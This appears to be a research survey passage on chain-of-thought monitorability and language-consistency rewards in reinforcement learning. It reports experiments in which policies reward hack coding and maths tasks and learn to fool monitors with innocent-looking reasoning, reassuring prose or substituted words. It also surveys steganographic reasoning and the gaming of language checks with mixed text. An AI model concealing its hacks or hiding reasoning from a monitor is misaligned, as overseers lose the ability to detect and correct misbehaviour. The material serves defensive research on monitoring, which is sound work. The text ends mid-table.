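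A later paper, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, lists three corresponding levels at which monitoring can fail.

| Failure | Could an ideal monitor detect the misbehaviour from the reasoning? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning omits the evidence | No | Make the reasoning more informative, or inspect the output |
| The evidence is there but unreadable | Yes | Use a monitor that can interpret the text, possibly the policy itself |
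| The monitor misjudges readable evidence | Yes | Use a more capable monitor or better instructions |

### Coding and mathematics under monitor pressure

Anwar and colleagues tested these ideas on three tasks with known loopholes. In the coding task, the policy saw two of a program's three tests and earned its reward by passing those two, so it could write code that worked only on them. In the mathematics task, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. In the third task, the policy translated theorems into the proof language Lean and earned its reward if the translation compiled, even if the translation was trivial.

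The policies were 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, trained with GRPO. To ensure that hacking occurred often enough to study, the experimenters first fine-tuned the coding policy on a few examples of it and put hints in the mathematics policy's instructions. The monitor, a Qwen2.5 model of the same size without further training, classified the policy as hacking or not hacking based on the prompt and the chain of thought. In some runs, the policy received extra reward when the monitor detected no hacking.

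In the coding task, this extra reward reduced hacking for about 400 steps, but then the policy learned to mislead the monitor and went back to hacking. In the other two tasks, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply even when its verdict was not in the reward, and adding the verdict made the fall worse. The policy wrote what looked like real working, with correct intermediate steps, and then gave an output that used the loophole.

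However, *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found that an answer-only reward can make reasoning easier to monitor early in training, though the improvement depends strongly on the training data.

Anwar and colleagues also had GPT-5.4-mini rate the final policies' reasoning from 0 to 4 for coverage (how completely the text sets out the reasoning behind the answer) and for legibility. Each cell gives coverage, then legibility.

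| Reward | Coding | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81; 4.00 | 2.13; 3.97 | 0.98; 4.00 |
| Task and monitor's verdict | 1.67; 4.00 | 3.27; 3.95 | 0.97; 4.00 |
| Task, verdict and informative reasoning | 2.60; 3.99 | 3.33; 3.95 | 2.47; 4.00 |

Monitor pressure left the text almost perfectly legible, which is strong evidence that the policy wasn't writing in an openly unreadable code. The coverage scores call for more caution because, in coding and mathematics, they rose under monitor pressure while the monitor became less accurate. A judge may give a high coverage score to a full account of an honest solution even if the policy didn't use that solution.

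### Paying for informative reasoning

The last row of the table comes from runs with a third reward, which pays the policy when its reasoning helps to predict its output. It requires no labels saying which outputs cheat. GRPO already samples several chains of thought for each prompt, so the procedure can compare them:

Î = log π(o | x, z) − log( average of π(o | x, z′) over every chain of thought z′ in the group )

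This estimates the mutual information between reasoning and output. Suppose the policy would write a program with probability 0.8 after its own chain of thought, but with probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the other three in the group. The average is 0.3, so the estimate is log(0.8/0.3), or 0.98. If all four chains of thought made the program equally likely, the estimate would be zero. Anwar and colleagues used groups of 16, divided the estimate by the length of the output, and capped the reward.

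A policy that writes innocent reasoning and then cheats should score badly, because the reasoning doesn't point to the cheating output. Stating the plan to cheat would earn this reward but set off the monitor. Solving the problem properly and describing the solution earns the reward without setting off the monitor. In the runs, the coding policy stopped hacking, the mathematics policy never started, and the Lean policy hacked much less but did not stop. In coding and mathematics, the monitor ended up about as accurate as when the experimenters used the true labels to reward reasoning that led it to the right verdict.

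A policy could try to earn the reward by repeating its answer in the reasoning. To test this, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B on science questions and told it about the reward. A judge found explicit attempts to game the reward in only about 1 per cent of responses. However, under one of the two prompts, the share of chains of thought that repeated the answer at least twice rose from 4 to 55 per cent, and the information estimate rose by about a quarter. Anwar and colleagues see no meaningful difference in the estimates, but the copying suggests that developers who use this reward should check for gaming.

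### When a private code would have earned the most

The information reward uses the policy's own probabilities, so a code that only the policy can decode would score very well. Anwar and colleagues ran an experiment in which such a code was the best possible strategy. The policy solved simple equations, and the monitor read the policy's reasoning and predicted whether the final answer would be correct. The policy earned reward for answering correctly and for leading the monitor to predict a wrong answer.

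With the task reward alone, a 3-billion-parameter policy solved nearly every equation in about 150 tokens. When it also earned reward for reasoning that the monitor rejected, the monitor rejected almost all of its reasoning. The policy achieved this by skipping steps, not by inventing a code, which shortened its responses to about 100 tokens and cut its accuracy to about 60 per cent.

The third reward penalised this omission, and five runs with it produced three kinds of behaviour:

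| Behaviour | Runs | Did it fool the monitor? | Did it solve the equations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote out nearly every step | 1 | No | Almost always |
| Left out some steps and included some misleading text | 3 | Partly | Partly |
| Wrote text that the monitor could not interpret | 1 | Yes | Rarely |

In the last run, the monitor was instructed not to treat incomplete reasoning as wrong, so leaving out reasoning no longer worked reliably. The text had the highest information estimate of any run, so it did predict the policy's answers, but most of those answers were wrong. The policy had learned private associations between text and answers but had no usable way to reason with them. This fits the earlier argument that an invented code is hard to reach because the starting policy so rarely produces one.

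The policy's prompt also encouraged it to think in various languages, to try to elicit hidden reasoning. The policy used several existing languages but generally did not go beyond them, and the monitor could read them. Switching languages helps a policy evade a monitor only if the monitor reads the new language poorly.

A 7-billion-parameter policy was better at misleading the monitor, succeeding almost every time under the original instructions. Even with the information reward, the monitor wrongly rejected 80 per cent of the policy's reasoning. With the stricter instructions, the policy took much longer to learn but still misled the monitor 90 per cent of the time. Adding the information reward then almost fully restored the monitor's accuracy. The experiments were small, and Anwar and colleagues excluded runs that put reasoning outside the designated section, so the counts don't show how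 often each behaviour would occur in general.

### Repairing a policy that has learned to hide

*Monitorability Is Trainable* adds a penalty aimed at private codes. It applies when the outputs that follow a given chain of thought move away from those the starting policy would produce after the same chain of thought. The policy can still learn to reason differently, but the penalty discourages it from giving old words new meanings.

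Anwar and colleagues tried this on a coding policy that had already learned to hide its hacks from a monitor. The repair stage used no task reward, labels or monitor.

| Policy | Outputs that hack | Hacks detected | False alarms | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training against the monitor | 86.3% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 11.2% |
| Rewarded only for longer reasoning | 64.4% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 26.5% |
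| Informative reasoning, no restraint | 10.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 20.7% |
| Informative reasoning with restraint | 26.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 48.6% |

Undetected hacks fell from about 85 per cent of outputs to about 17. Most of the drop came from less hacking, since the monitor still missed more than 60 per cent of the hacks that remained. Anwar and colleagues combined reasoning from one policy with code-writing from the other and found that the gain in correct programs came mainly from the new reasoning. The starting policy could already turn such reasoning into correct code but rarely produced the reasoning itself.

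These tests did not cover a starting policy that already used a private code. The restraint preserves the meanings that text has for the starting policy, so it would tend to preserve that code too. In that case, a developer would need to measure the change from an earlier, readable checkpoint.

### When omission is not an option

The clearest case of substituted reasoning comes from Skaf and colleagues, whose tasks discouraged models from leaving out their reasoning. They trained models to multiply large numbers, follow a series of coin flips and answer questions about characters in stories. In each task, a simple program deducted reward when the chain of thought contained forbidden strings that the model would normally use. In the multiplication and coin-flip tasks, very short responses also lost reward.

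The policies replaced the forbidden strings with others and kept using the same method. To test whether the substitutes mattered, Skaf and colleagues started the reasoning on every coin-flip problem with the same substitute. Accuracy fell from 98 per cent to about 55, close to chance, but stayed at 98 per cent when the reasoning started with neutral text. The policy therefore relied on the substitutes to reach its answer.

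In the story task, the policy also began to replace names that had not appeared in training. A penalty on a few words can therefore teach a model a more general habit of replacing words. This is a concern for developers who train models to avoid harmless but unsightly language in their reasoning.

Skaf and colleagues made the behaviour easier to find in the first two tasks by keeping the policy's sampling varied and introducing the penalties in stages, after it had learned the task. Even so, only one of three coin-flip runs succeeded. The monitor was also extremely weak, since a string search misses any synonym that its author forgot. A person or a language model could follow much of the resulting reasoning, so whether it counts as encoded depends on the reader. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) describes it as still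 legible.

### How well models can reason in code

An early paper, *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023), taught a model a simple scheme for encoding its reasoning on a toy task, but noted that models might find encoded reasoning very hard to learn because their pretraining data contains so little of it.

Guo, Sleight and Roger (2025) tested this directly in *All Code, No Thought*. They prompted and fine-tuned up to ten models to solve mathematics problems while reasoning in each of 28 ciphers. Accuracy could drop substantially even when a model could translate the same cipher accurately into English. Models did better with ciphers that are common in pretraining data, and accuracy improved only slowly with additional fine-tuning. The forum post *investigating encoded reasoning in llms* suggests that accuracy drops because putting reasoning into an unusual form competes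 with solving the problem.

In newer measurements, Schulz and colleagues separate the skill of reasoning in openly unreadable text from the skill of hiding a computation inside an ordinary-looking answer to another question. They also tested whether models could hide a message supplied in the prompt, which requires no computation.

| Training | Openly unreadable reasoning | Hiding a supplied message | Hiding a computation |
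|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, one model | Almost immediate | Within about 100 steps | 69% accuracy after 760 steps; guessing gives 50% |
| Supervised training, six models | Within 200 steps | 300 to 2,100 steps | 900 to 10,200 steps, and several attempts failed |

The tasks behind the first column and *All Code, No Thought* differ greatly, so the speed in that column need not contradict the paper. Schulz and colleagues' models tracked a small quantity through a few steps and, in the runs shown here, received the encoding in advance. Following a given code through five simple steps is much easier than solving a mathematics problem in it.

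When a policy designed its own scheme, it again quickly learned openly unreadable reasoning, while its hidden computation stayed barely above chance. A policy can therefore invent a code when instructed to, but the experiment doesn't show that it would look for one unprompted.

Hidden computation succeeded with one repetitive cover task that involved many arbitrary choices. GPT-5.5 reached 92 per cent accuracy on it, compared with 46 per cent when it answered without any working. A 397-billion-parameter model learned to use the supplied encoding within 30 steps when rewarded only for its final answer, while a 35-billion-parameter model stayed at chance under the same reward. Larger policies may find hidden reasoning more easily. Schulz and colleagues did not apply reinforcement learning to the most capable models.

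If a policy developed a code, researchers might try to read its internal activity instead of its text. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) explores this with a model fine-tuned to reason in a simple cipher, but cautions that reinforcement learning could produce codes that are more complex and correspond less closely to English.

### Making a penalty harder to evade

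A policy can't evade a monitor that reads its output just by leaving its plan unstated, because the misbehaviour itself has to appear in the output. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested such monitors on Qwen3-4B, which wrote no chain of thought, in a coding task where the policy could interfere with its own tests. Penalties from a prompted judge still failed to prevent hacking in most runs. The policy learned to surround its hacks with reassuring explanations rather than develop an encoding, and the average share of prose in hacking responses rose from 10 to 22 per cent.

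This is an elicitation error because the judge could see the evidence but misread it. A policy can learn to exploit consistent mistakes but not random ones. To see how much this difference matters, Wong and colleagues built artificial monitors from the true labels and made them wrong at random. Those with 70 and 90 per cent accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training.

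The artificial monitors also show when an honest attempt earns more than a hack on average. A hack earned 3.5 points, and an alarm subtracted 3. With a 90 per cent accurate monitor, a hack therefore earned 0.8 points on average. An honest attempt earned 1.25, given a 35 per cent chance of solving the problem and a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm. By the same calculation, the two are equal at an accuracy of about 83 per cent. Honest attempts earn more on easier problems, which may be why only 60 per cent of unmonitored runs learned to hack on an easy set of problems, while all of them did on a hard set.

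Small or infrequent penalties did not stop hacking. Large penalties suppressed it better but strengthened the incentive to evade the monitor. With one of the strongest settings, 40 per cent of runs ended up producing only incorrect answers.

Testing with a second judge offers limited protection. In three runs, accuracy fell by 43 per cent for the judge used in training and by 30 to 34 per cent for three judges the policy had never trained against. More capable judges lost less accuracy during training, even though all the judges had scored about the same beforehand.

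Better-designed penalties can work. Wong and colleagues combined a stronger judge, a lower threshold for alarms and easier problems. In a medical chat task, this reduced the policy's agreement with patients' mistaken diagnoses to the level of a policy trained without the loophole. In a biography task, it eliminated the rise in invented facts. Penalising a monitor's alarms therefore carries a serious risk of the result Baker and colleagues found, but doesn't always lead to it.

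### Rewarding disclosure instead

*Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the reward in the opposite way, to train a model to report when something in its prompt affected its answer. The data are pairs of tasks, one plain and one with a planted influence, which could be extra evidence, a suggested answer, pressure to answer wrongly or an incentive to deceive.

Each of the three training methods generally made the planted influences easier for monitors to detect. In the first, the model learned to imitate responses from a copy of itself that had received private guidance on explaining the influence. The second used reinforcement learning, with rewards from judges that assessed the reasoning and the final answer. In the third, the model wrote its own responses and learned from a guided copy's feedback on them.

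The size of the improvement is harder to establish, because a model might have given the same answer without the influence. Suppose the model gives the suggested answer 60 per cent of the time with a hint and 20 per cent without it. The hint then caused at least two-thirds of those answers. If the monitor reports an influence in 60 per cent of them, the share of *caused* answers that it detects could be anywhere from 40 to 90 per cent. Fu and colleagues derive these limits in general:

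(T + R − 1) / R ≤ detection rate for caused answers ≤ T / R

where T is the observed detection rate and R is the proportional drop in target answers when the influence is removed. Values below 0 or above 1 become 0 or 1. Earlier work reported only the upper limit. The choice can change the conclusion: for one model on logic problems with suggested answers, the third method raised a score based on the upper limit by 12 points and lowered the one based on the lower limit by 6.

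To compare penalising alarms with rewarding disclosure, suppose cheating always earns 1 point and an honest attempt earns 0.3 on average. An alarm subtracts 1 point, an accurate account of what influenced the answer adds 0.5, and the monitor detects cheating only when the policy's output reveals it.

| Behaviour | Task reward | With alarm penalty | With disclosure reward | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
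| Honest attempt, accurately described | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cheating, admitted | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Cheating, concealed | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Under the alarm penalty, concealed cheating gets the highest reward, and a larger penalty widens the gap between concealed and admitted cheating. The disclosure reward makes admitted cheating the best choice. It doesn't stop the cheating, but it lets the developer see the loophole and close it. Combining the two makes concealed cheating the best choice again, because the penalty for admitting the cheating is larger than the disclosure reward. A disclosure reward works only if admitting the cheating doesn't trigger a larger penalty elsewhere in training.

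It also requires someone to know what the accurate account is. Fu and colleagues knew because they had planted each influence, but a developer who has not yet discovered a loophole does not. A judge that rewards confessions for being plausible could teach the policy to report influences that had no effect on its answer.

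## Rewards that keep a model in a readable language, and how they are gamed

A simple program can usually identify the language of a model's confession, even though a judge may be unable to tell whether the confession is accurate. Developers who want readable reasoning therefore often reward a model for using a particular language, as WALAR did for translation. These rewards usually keep most of the text in the right language, but they tend to lower accuracy, and a model can sometimes pass the check with a mixture of languages that its readers can't follow.

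### Rewarding the share of target-language words

Because R1-Zero had mixed languages in its chain of thought, DeepSeek added a second reward when it trained R1:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

A chain of thought with 180 Chinese words out of 200 earns a reward of 0.9. Kirouane and Petrocheilos note that rewarding a model this way caused a small measured drop in reasoning performance.

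Partial credit for using the target language lets GRPO reinforce progress before any output is entirely in that language. On easy problems, where every answer in a group is correct and only the language varies, partial credit can train the model to avoid even an occasional useful English term. The weight of the language reward also matters. If the target language is Chinese, and language and accuracy are worth 1 point each, a correct answer with English reasoning scores the same as a wrong answer with Chinese reasoning.

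*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* tested a language-consistency reward on the Llama run in which Ukrainian had almost disappeared. The reward prevented nearly all of the collapse but reduced accuracy. The reduction was small for the Qwen model trained on Korean GSM8K. On general-knowledge questions, the reward lowered that model's accuracy from 31.5 to 31.0 per cent and raised its share of Korean words from 72 to 75 per cent. However, the model had mostly kept to Korean without the reward, so there was little to correct.

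### Soft and strict rewards

A language reward has to outweigh the accuracy the policy loses by not reasoning in English. In *Think Natively*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared a soft reward with the strict one they used to train the M-Thinker models. Both rely on langdetect, a program that identifies a text's language. The strict reward requires langdetect to find only the prompt's language in both the reasoning and the answer.

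| Output | Soft reward | M-Thinker's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, in the prompt's language | 1.0 | 1 to 2 |
| Wrong, in the prompt's language | 0.1 | 0 |
| Correct, in English | 0.9 | −1 |
| Wrong, in English | 0 | −1 |

Suppose the policy is correct with probability p in the prompt's language and q in English. Under the soft reward, it earns 0.9p + 0.1 on average in the prompt's language and 0.9q in English. It therefore earns more by staying in the prompt's language unless English is at least about 11 percentage points more accurate. Under M-Thinker's reward, it earns less in English however accurate English is.

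The experiments used models that were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, with prompts in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. The table gives averages over the five languages on MMATH, a multilingual set of competition problems.

| Training | 7B: in the prompt's language | 7B: correct | 1.5B: in the prompt's language | 1.5B: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reward only | 0% | 65.9% | 0% | 50.0% |
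| Soft language reward | 76.0% | 56.6% | 0% | 46.8% |
| M-Thinker, first round | 99.2% | 57.2% | 99.2% | 35.6% |
| M-Thinker, second round | 98.3% | 63.7% | 99.5% | 42.7% |

The 11-point limit fits these results fairly well. In the smaller model, English reasoning was 14 points more accurate than M-Thinker's first round, and the soft reward failed completely. In the larger model, the difference was 9 points, and the soft reward worked in four of the five languages. The exception was Korean, which had the largest difference, at 13 points. Japanese fits less well, because the soft reward worked there despite a 12-point difference. Korean was also the least common of the five languages before reinforcement learning, at 0.6 per cent of outputs, so the policy may have sampled it too rarely to learn it.

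The loss from the strict reward was clearest in M-Thinker's first round, at 9 points for the larger model and 14 for the smaller one. The second round recovered much of that loss, but the models trained on accuracy alone did not get a second round. Zhang and colleagues also made the strict reward easier to learn from by choosing only questions that the model had solved in the prompt's language in some but not all of eight attempts.

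The range from 1 to 2 in M-Thinker's reward comes from a bonus for correct answers. A judge, DeepSeek-V3, compares the reasoning with the model's own correct English reasoning on the same problem and rates how many of the intermediate results match. Without this bonus, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 35.6 to 31.7 per cent. The gain depended on how well the judge understood the languages. When Zhang and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V3 with the older Qwen2.5-7B, the bonus brought no improvement.

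### Hints that fade during training

A strict reward teaches nothing if every output in a group fails. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LANG*, address this by giving the policy the beginning of a good solution in the prompt's language and letting it finish. Their reward is 1 if the language, format and answer are all correct, and 0 otherwise. The share of the solution that the policy receives at step t is

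½ × (1 + cos(πt / T))

where T is the step at which the hints stop. With a solution of 400 tokens, the hint shrinks to 341 tokens a quarter of the way through, 200 halfway and 58 at three-quarters.

Hints can stop earlier for languages that need less help. Fan and colleagues sort the languages into three groups by how much data is available. For each group, they track how often a set of outputs contains at least one with a positive advantage, and they remove the hints once this rate passes a threshold. A set in which every output succeeds counts as a failure under this measure, because none of its outputs has a positive advantage, but this should rarely matter on difficult problems.

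The table shows the percentage of MMATH answers that were both correct and in the prompt's language, averaged over ten languages.

| Training | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Accuracy and format reward | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| With a language reward | 16.8 | 26.3 |
| M-Thinker's method | 15.3 | 24.4 |
| Language reward and fading hints (LANG) | 17.7 | 28.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from the language reward. Fading hints add 0.9 points for the smaller model and 2.3 for the larger one, and they require a stronger model to write solutions in every training language. In the 7B run, the score dropped to 3.1 when Fan and colleagues removed the language reward but kept the hints, and it was 10.1 when they kept the reward but never shortened the hints. Their pilot study, which also used permanent hints, may explain the second result. Its policy earned more reward during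 training than one without hints, but it did worse and repeated itself much more at test time, when it had to start solutions by itself.

### Passing the language check with mixed text

These results depend on the same kind of detector as the rewards, so they would not reveal a policy that had learned to fool it. Zhang and colleagues had people read M-Thinker's responses to 20 questions in each language. In the five training languages, the readers found code-switching in 31 per cent of the 1.5B model's responses and 6 per cent of the 7B model's, although the detector had passed more than 98 per cent for both models. Zhang and colleagues consider the problem minor, and a single foreign word might have been enough for a response to count. Still, the gap suggests that a policy could mix languages in many of its responses without the detector catching it.

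Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, found a clearer case when they reproduced M-Thinker's method on Qwen3 base models. The policy often wrote poor reasoning that contained many Chinese and English words. In their example, fragments of Thai surround reasoning in English and Chinese, and there is enough Thai for the detector to label the whole text as Thai.

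The language check mostly worked when Wang and colleagues used it with only a small bonus, so the added reward for matching English reasoning probably caused it to fail here. The policy reasons better in English and Chinese, so it can reproduce the English intermediate results more easily in those languages. The added reward can be as large as the reward for a correct answer, so evading the check can increase the total reward much more than it would with accuracy alone. A check that works in one training run may therefore fail in another that adds a new reward.

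To measure mixing more finely, Wang and colleagues label each line of the reasoning separately and ignore lines that contain only mathematics:

language share = lines in the target language / all lines that contain words

Their own method, PCS, uses this share in the reward. It first fine-tunes the model on English solutions in which 30 per cent of the lines are in the target language. During reinforcement learning, a correct answer earns 1 point, or 1.1 if its language share reaches a threshold. The threshold starts at 10 per cent and rises by 10 percentage points whenever at least 90 per cent of correct, properly formatted responses meet it, up to 95 per cent.

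The table gives averages over five languages on MMATH. "Both" means an answer was correct and at least 90% of its lines were in the target language.

| Reward | 4B: lines in target language | 4B: correct | 4B: both | 8B: lines in target language | 8B: correct | 8B: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1.0% | 32.9% | 0.0% | 7.3% | 40.0% | 0.1% |
| Small bonus, whole response | 93.3% | 26.8% | 20.2% | 98.2% | 31.8% | 30.2% |
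| M-Thinker's method | 86.4% | 35.2% | 23.4% | 93.6% | 38.8% | 34.0% |
| PCS | 97.5% | 33.0% | 32.3% | 97.6% | 38.3% | 37.1% |

By this measure, most of the lines from M-Thinker's method were in the target language, so the example with scraps of Thai was extreme. When Wang and colleagues counted only answers with at least 80 per cent of their lines in the target language, M-Thinker's method scored 38.2 and PCS 37.9. With the threshold raised to 95 per cent, PCS still scored 34.3, but M-Thinker's method scored only 22.9. Two-fifths of the answers that M-Thinker's method got right at the looser threshold therefore had between 5 and 20 per cent of their lines in other languages.

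Models trained with PCS were almost as accurate as those trained on accuracy alone. Different starting data may partly explain this, because the other methods began with solutions from a stronger model. The gradual threshold also seems to help accuracy. When Wang and colleagues replaced it with a bonus proportional to the language share, the policy switched languages faster but was less accurate throughout training.

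The comparison with M-Thinker comes from a paper proposing a rival method, and it used different base models and data. M-Thinker did better than a plain language reward in that comparison, but slightly worse when Fan and colleagues reproduced it. Neither reproduction establishes how good the original method is, but the gaming Wang and colleagues describe is consistent with what Zhang and colleagues' human readers found.

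### Choosing a finer check

Suppose a response has 84 lines of Thai and 16 lines of English, all of similar length. The result depends on the check.

| Check | Result | How a policy might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| One label for the whole response | Probably passes as Thai | Add just enough Thai to get the right label |
| Share of words | About 0.84 | Pad the reasoning with Thai filler |
| Share of lines, with a threshold of 95 per cent | Fails | Put the English on one long line, or replace words with symbols |

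Wang and colleagues observed the first of these tactics. The others are possibilities that a developer could test before training. A finer check makes a mixture of languages harder to hide, but it doesn't measure the quality of the Thai reasoning, and fluent filler in the right language passes all three checks. The detector also makes more mistakes on a single short line than on a whole page, so a very high threshold may penalize text that is in the right language.

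Counting characters from the wrong script is cheaper and can catch a single stray letter. Ye and Vickers (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Data-Efficient Code-Switched ASR*, used such a check to train Qwen2-Audio, a model that transcribes speech, on recordings that switch between English and another language. Their reward was

−(character error rate) + 0.05 × S

where S is 1 if every letter belongs to a script used by either language, and 0 otherwise. The character error rate is the number of corrections needed to turn the output into the reference transcript, divided by the length of the reference.

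Before this training, 18.1 per cent of the model's transcripts of conversations in languages with non-Latin scripts contained characters from an unrelated script. After training on the error rate alone, the figure was 18.6 per cent. Adding the script reward and a second practice pass, in which the model revised its best draft, reduced it to 11.0 per cent without increasing the error rate. The second pass alone did not help on these recordings, so the script reward probably caused most of the reduction.

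Training on the error rate did fix a different fault. The model at first translated the non-English speech into English in 37 per cent of these transcripts, but after training it did so in only 1.1 per cent. A translation gets nearly every character wrong, so it loses a lot of reward. One stray character in a transcript of 100 characters reduces the reward by only 0.01, while the script reward adds 0.05 to that penalty. Measuring an error is therefore not enough to remove it if fixing it earns very little reward compared with everything else that varies in the group.

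The script check misses some language switches. It allows English letters in every transcript, so it can't detect a translation into English. It also can't detect Chinese words in a Japanese transcript if they use characters that both languages share. With the script reward, 32 per cent of the Korean–English transcripts still contained a wrong script, down from 56 per cent.

### Translating before scoring

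A developer can also translate every output into a language that the evaluator scores accurately, such as English. In principle this removes the score gap, since the evaluator receives only English whether the policy wrote Hindi or Kazakh. But the translator's mistakes then become errors in the reward.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, tested this with a Llama model that had learned preferences from English data. They used the change in the model's own probabilities as the score:

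score = β × log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) − α × length

Here π₀ is the model before preference training, so a response scores well if that training made it more likely. The second term penalises long responses. Yang and colleagues used the score to choose the better of two responses and compared its choices with GPT-4o's on 100 pairs in each language. The table covers Spanish, Russian, German and French.

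| What the model scored | Agreement with GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Original question and original answer | 54–57% |
| English question and translated answer | 46–48% |
| English question, original answer and an instruction naming the answer's language | 61–69% |

Translating the answer made the score no better than guessing. Yang and colleagues suspect that translation distorted the answers. The scorer also works from exact word probabilities, so an awkward translation could change the result even if it preserved the meaning. A better translator and a judge less sensitive to wording might do much better. The third method is attractive because it translates only the question, which the policy does not write and can't manipulate. It also indicates which language the user wanted, information the translation metrics lacked.

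Translation can hide errors as well as add them. Suppose a Kazakh answer gives the boiling point of water as 10 degrees Celsius. The translator may correct this to 100, and the evaluator will then reward a wrong answer. A fluent translator may also fix broken grammar or turn a vague step into a clear one. Training would then reward the policy for text that the translator can repair, even if a Kazakh reader couldn't understand it.

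A developer can measure this by translating the matched items from a coverage audit and recalculating the detection rate. If the rate falls from 90 to 70 per cent when the items are translated into English from a language the evaluator already reads, the translator is losing or repairing many of the planted flaws. Translation also removes the evidence that the policy used the wrong language, so the developer still needs to check the language of the original text. For a private code, there may be no translator.

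### Blocking tokens and raising the KL penalty

Instead of rewarding the right language, a developer can make the wrong one impossible to write. Before the policy chooses each token, the sampling program sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero and scales up the rest:

new probability = old probability / total probability of all allowed tokens

Suppose the next token would be English with probability 0.6, one Chinese token with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.1. Blocking English raises the probabilities of the two Chinese tokens to 0.75 and 0.25. The policy can't write a blocked token, but it can still write English words phonetically in Chinese characters. Blocking works better for scripts than for languages, because languages such as English and Spanish share most of their letters and many of their tokens. Mathematics, code and names also often need Latin letters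 in any language.

During training, the block on English has to apply both when the policy generates text and when the update recalculates the probabilities. If it applies only during generation, the probability of the first Chinese token appears to fall from 0.75 to 0.3 before any training update. The ratio of new to old probability is then 0.4, well below the range of 0.8 to 1.2 that a typical clipping rule allows. Blocking may also leave the model's preference for English intact, in which case English returns when the block is removed.

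A gentler method is to steer the first word of the reasoning. Wang and colleagues made Qwen3-4B begin its reasoning with "Okay" in the prompt's language. On MMATH, this raised the share of lines in that language from 8 to 93 per cent, and accuracy barely changed. On the mathematics questions of MMLU-ProX, another multilingual test, accuracy fell from 65 to 26 per cent. A written instruction to use the prompt's language reduced accuracy far less, but only about 10 per cent of lines on MMATH were in the right language. These methods are easy to try, but a developer has to measure how much they reduce accuracy on each kind of task.

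A stronger KL penalty discourages every departure from the starting model, including useful ones. By the odds formula, doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 has these effects:

| Behaviour | Starting share | Share at β = 0.1 | Share at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language with an unearned bonus of 0.5 | 1% | 60% | 11% |
| Correct answers to a moderately hard problem | 10% | over 99.9% | 94% |
| Correct answers to a very hard problem | 1% | 99.6% | 60% |

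A correct answer earns 1 point here and a wrong one earns nothing. The stronger penalty prevents most of the language shift. It does little harm on problems the model can already sometimes solve, but it does harm on the hardest problems, which are often the reason for training. Standard GRPO doesn't follow the formula exactly, so the exact percentages would differ in a real run.

The penalty also doesn't help if the starting model has the wrong habit. Wang and colleagues wanted to move their policy away from English reasoning, and the KL penalty slowed the change. They used a small β of 0.001 and replaced the frozen copy with the current policy whenever the measured divergence exceeded 0.2. These resets let the policy keep changing, but they also remove the limit on how far it can drift from the original model.

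### Attacking the reward before training

Policies find flaws in a reward by trying many outputs, and a developer can look for some of those flaws first. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did this for the Qwen model they had taught to reason in Greek. On Greek questions, the model still left out the requested answer line 24 per cent of the time and mixed its answer into its reasoning 3.5 per cent of the time. When told to reason in English about a Greek question, it did so only 45 per cent of the time.

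Their reward had five parts, all calculated by fixed rules rather than a judge:

- the final number is correct;
- the reasoning is in the language of the question, or in another language if the prompt requests it;
- the answer line is present;
- the response finishes within 1,536 tokens;
- the model obeys any instruction about its reasoning language.

Before training, the researchers wrote 28 attacks on this reward. Some gave only the answer, or listed many numbers in the hope that one would match. Others hid English reasoning in a code block, stopped partway through a number or did not follow the language instruction. One padded the response with fluent Greek that contained no calculation, and another made that padding ten times longer.

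The attacks exposed three exploits in the draft reward. In one, fluent Greek with no calculation received full marks. Kirouane and Petrocheilos responded by requiring the reasoning to contain at least one intermediate value that did not repeat the answer. They did not set a minimum length because padding would satisfy it. The new rule blocks empty filler, but a policy could still try to satisfy it with an irrelevant number.

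An earlier check of their scoring program had found a flaw specific to Greek. Greek writes seventeen thousand five hundred as 17.500, which the program read as 17.5. It wrongly marked five of six answers in this format as incorrect. This barely affected the benchmark results, but the same error in a reward would have penalized the model for writing numbers in the normal Greek way. The reward therefore used a program that could parse both conventions.

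A test run revealed another problem that the attacks could not catch. When the reward program did not receive the language instruction, the part of the reward for obeying it was always zero, and no error appeared. Training would have continued without that part. Kirouane and Petrocheilos changed the training program so that it would not start without these instructions and would check afterwards that they had reached the reward program.

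They then trained four versions of the model with GRPO, using the same 2,000 prompts, random seed and hardware. They sampled eight responses per prompt and used no KL penalty. One version received random rewards, because earlier work had found that even these can improve Qwen models. If this version improved as much as the others on some measure, they would withdraw their claim about that measure.

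Before training began, they also set the conditions for success and for stopping a run. A run would stop if its outputs lost variety, if responses became more than twice as long as before, if the reward rose while more answer lines went missing, or if any part of the reward reached its maximum too early. No run met these stopping conditions. Each run took about 39 hours on two GPUs.

| Version | Reasons in Greek | Answer line missing | Answer mixed into reasoning | Obeys "reason in English" | Accuracy |
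|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 97.98% | 24.1% | 3.53% | 44.8% | 73.7% |
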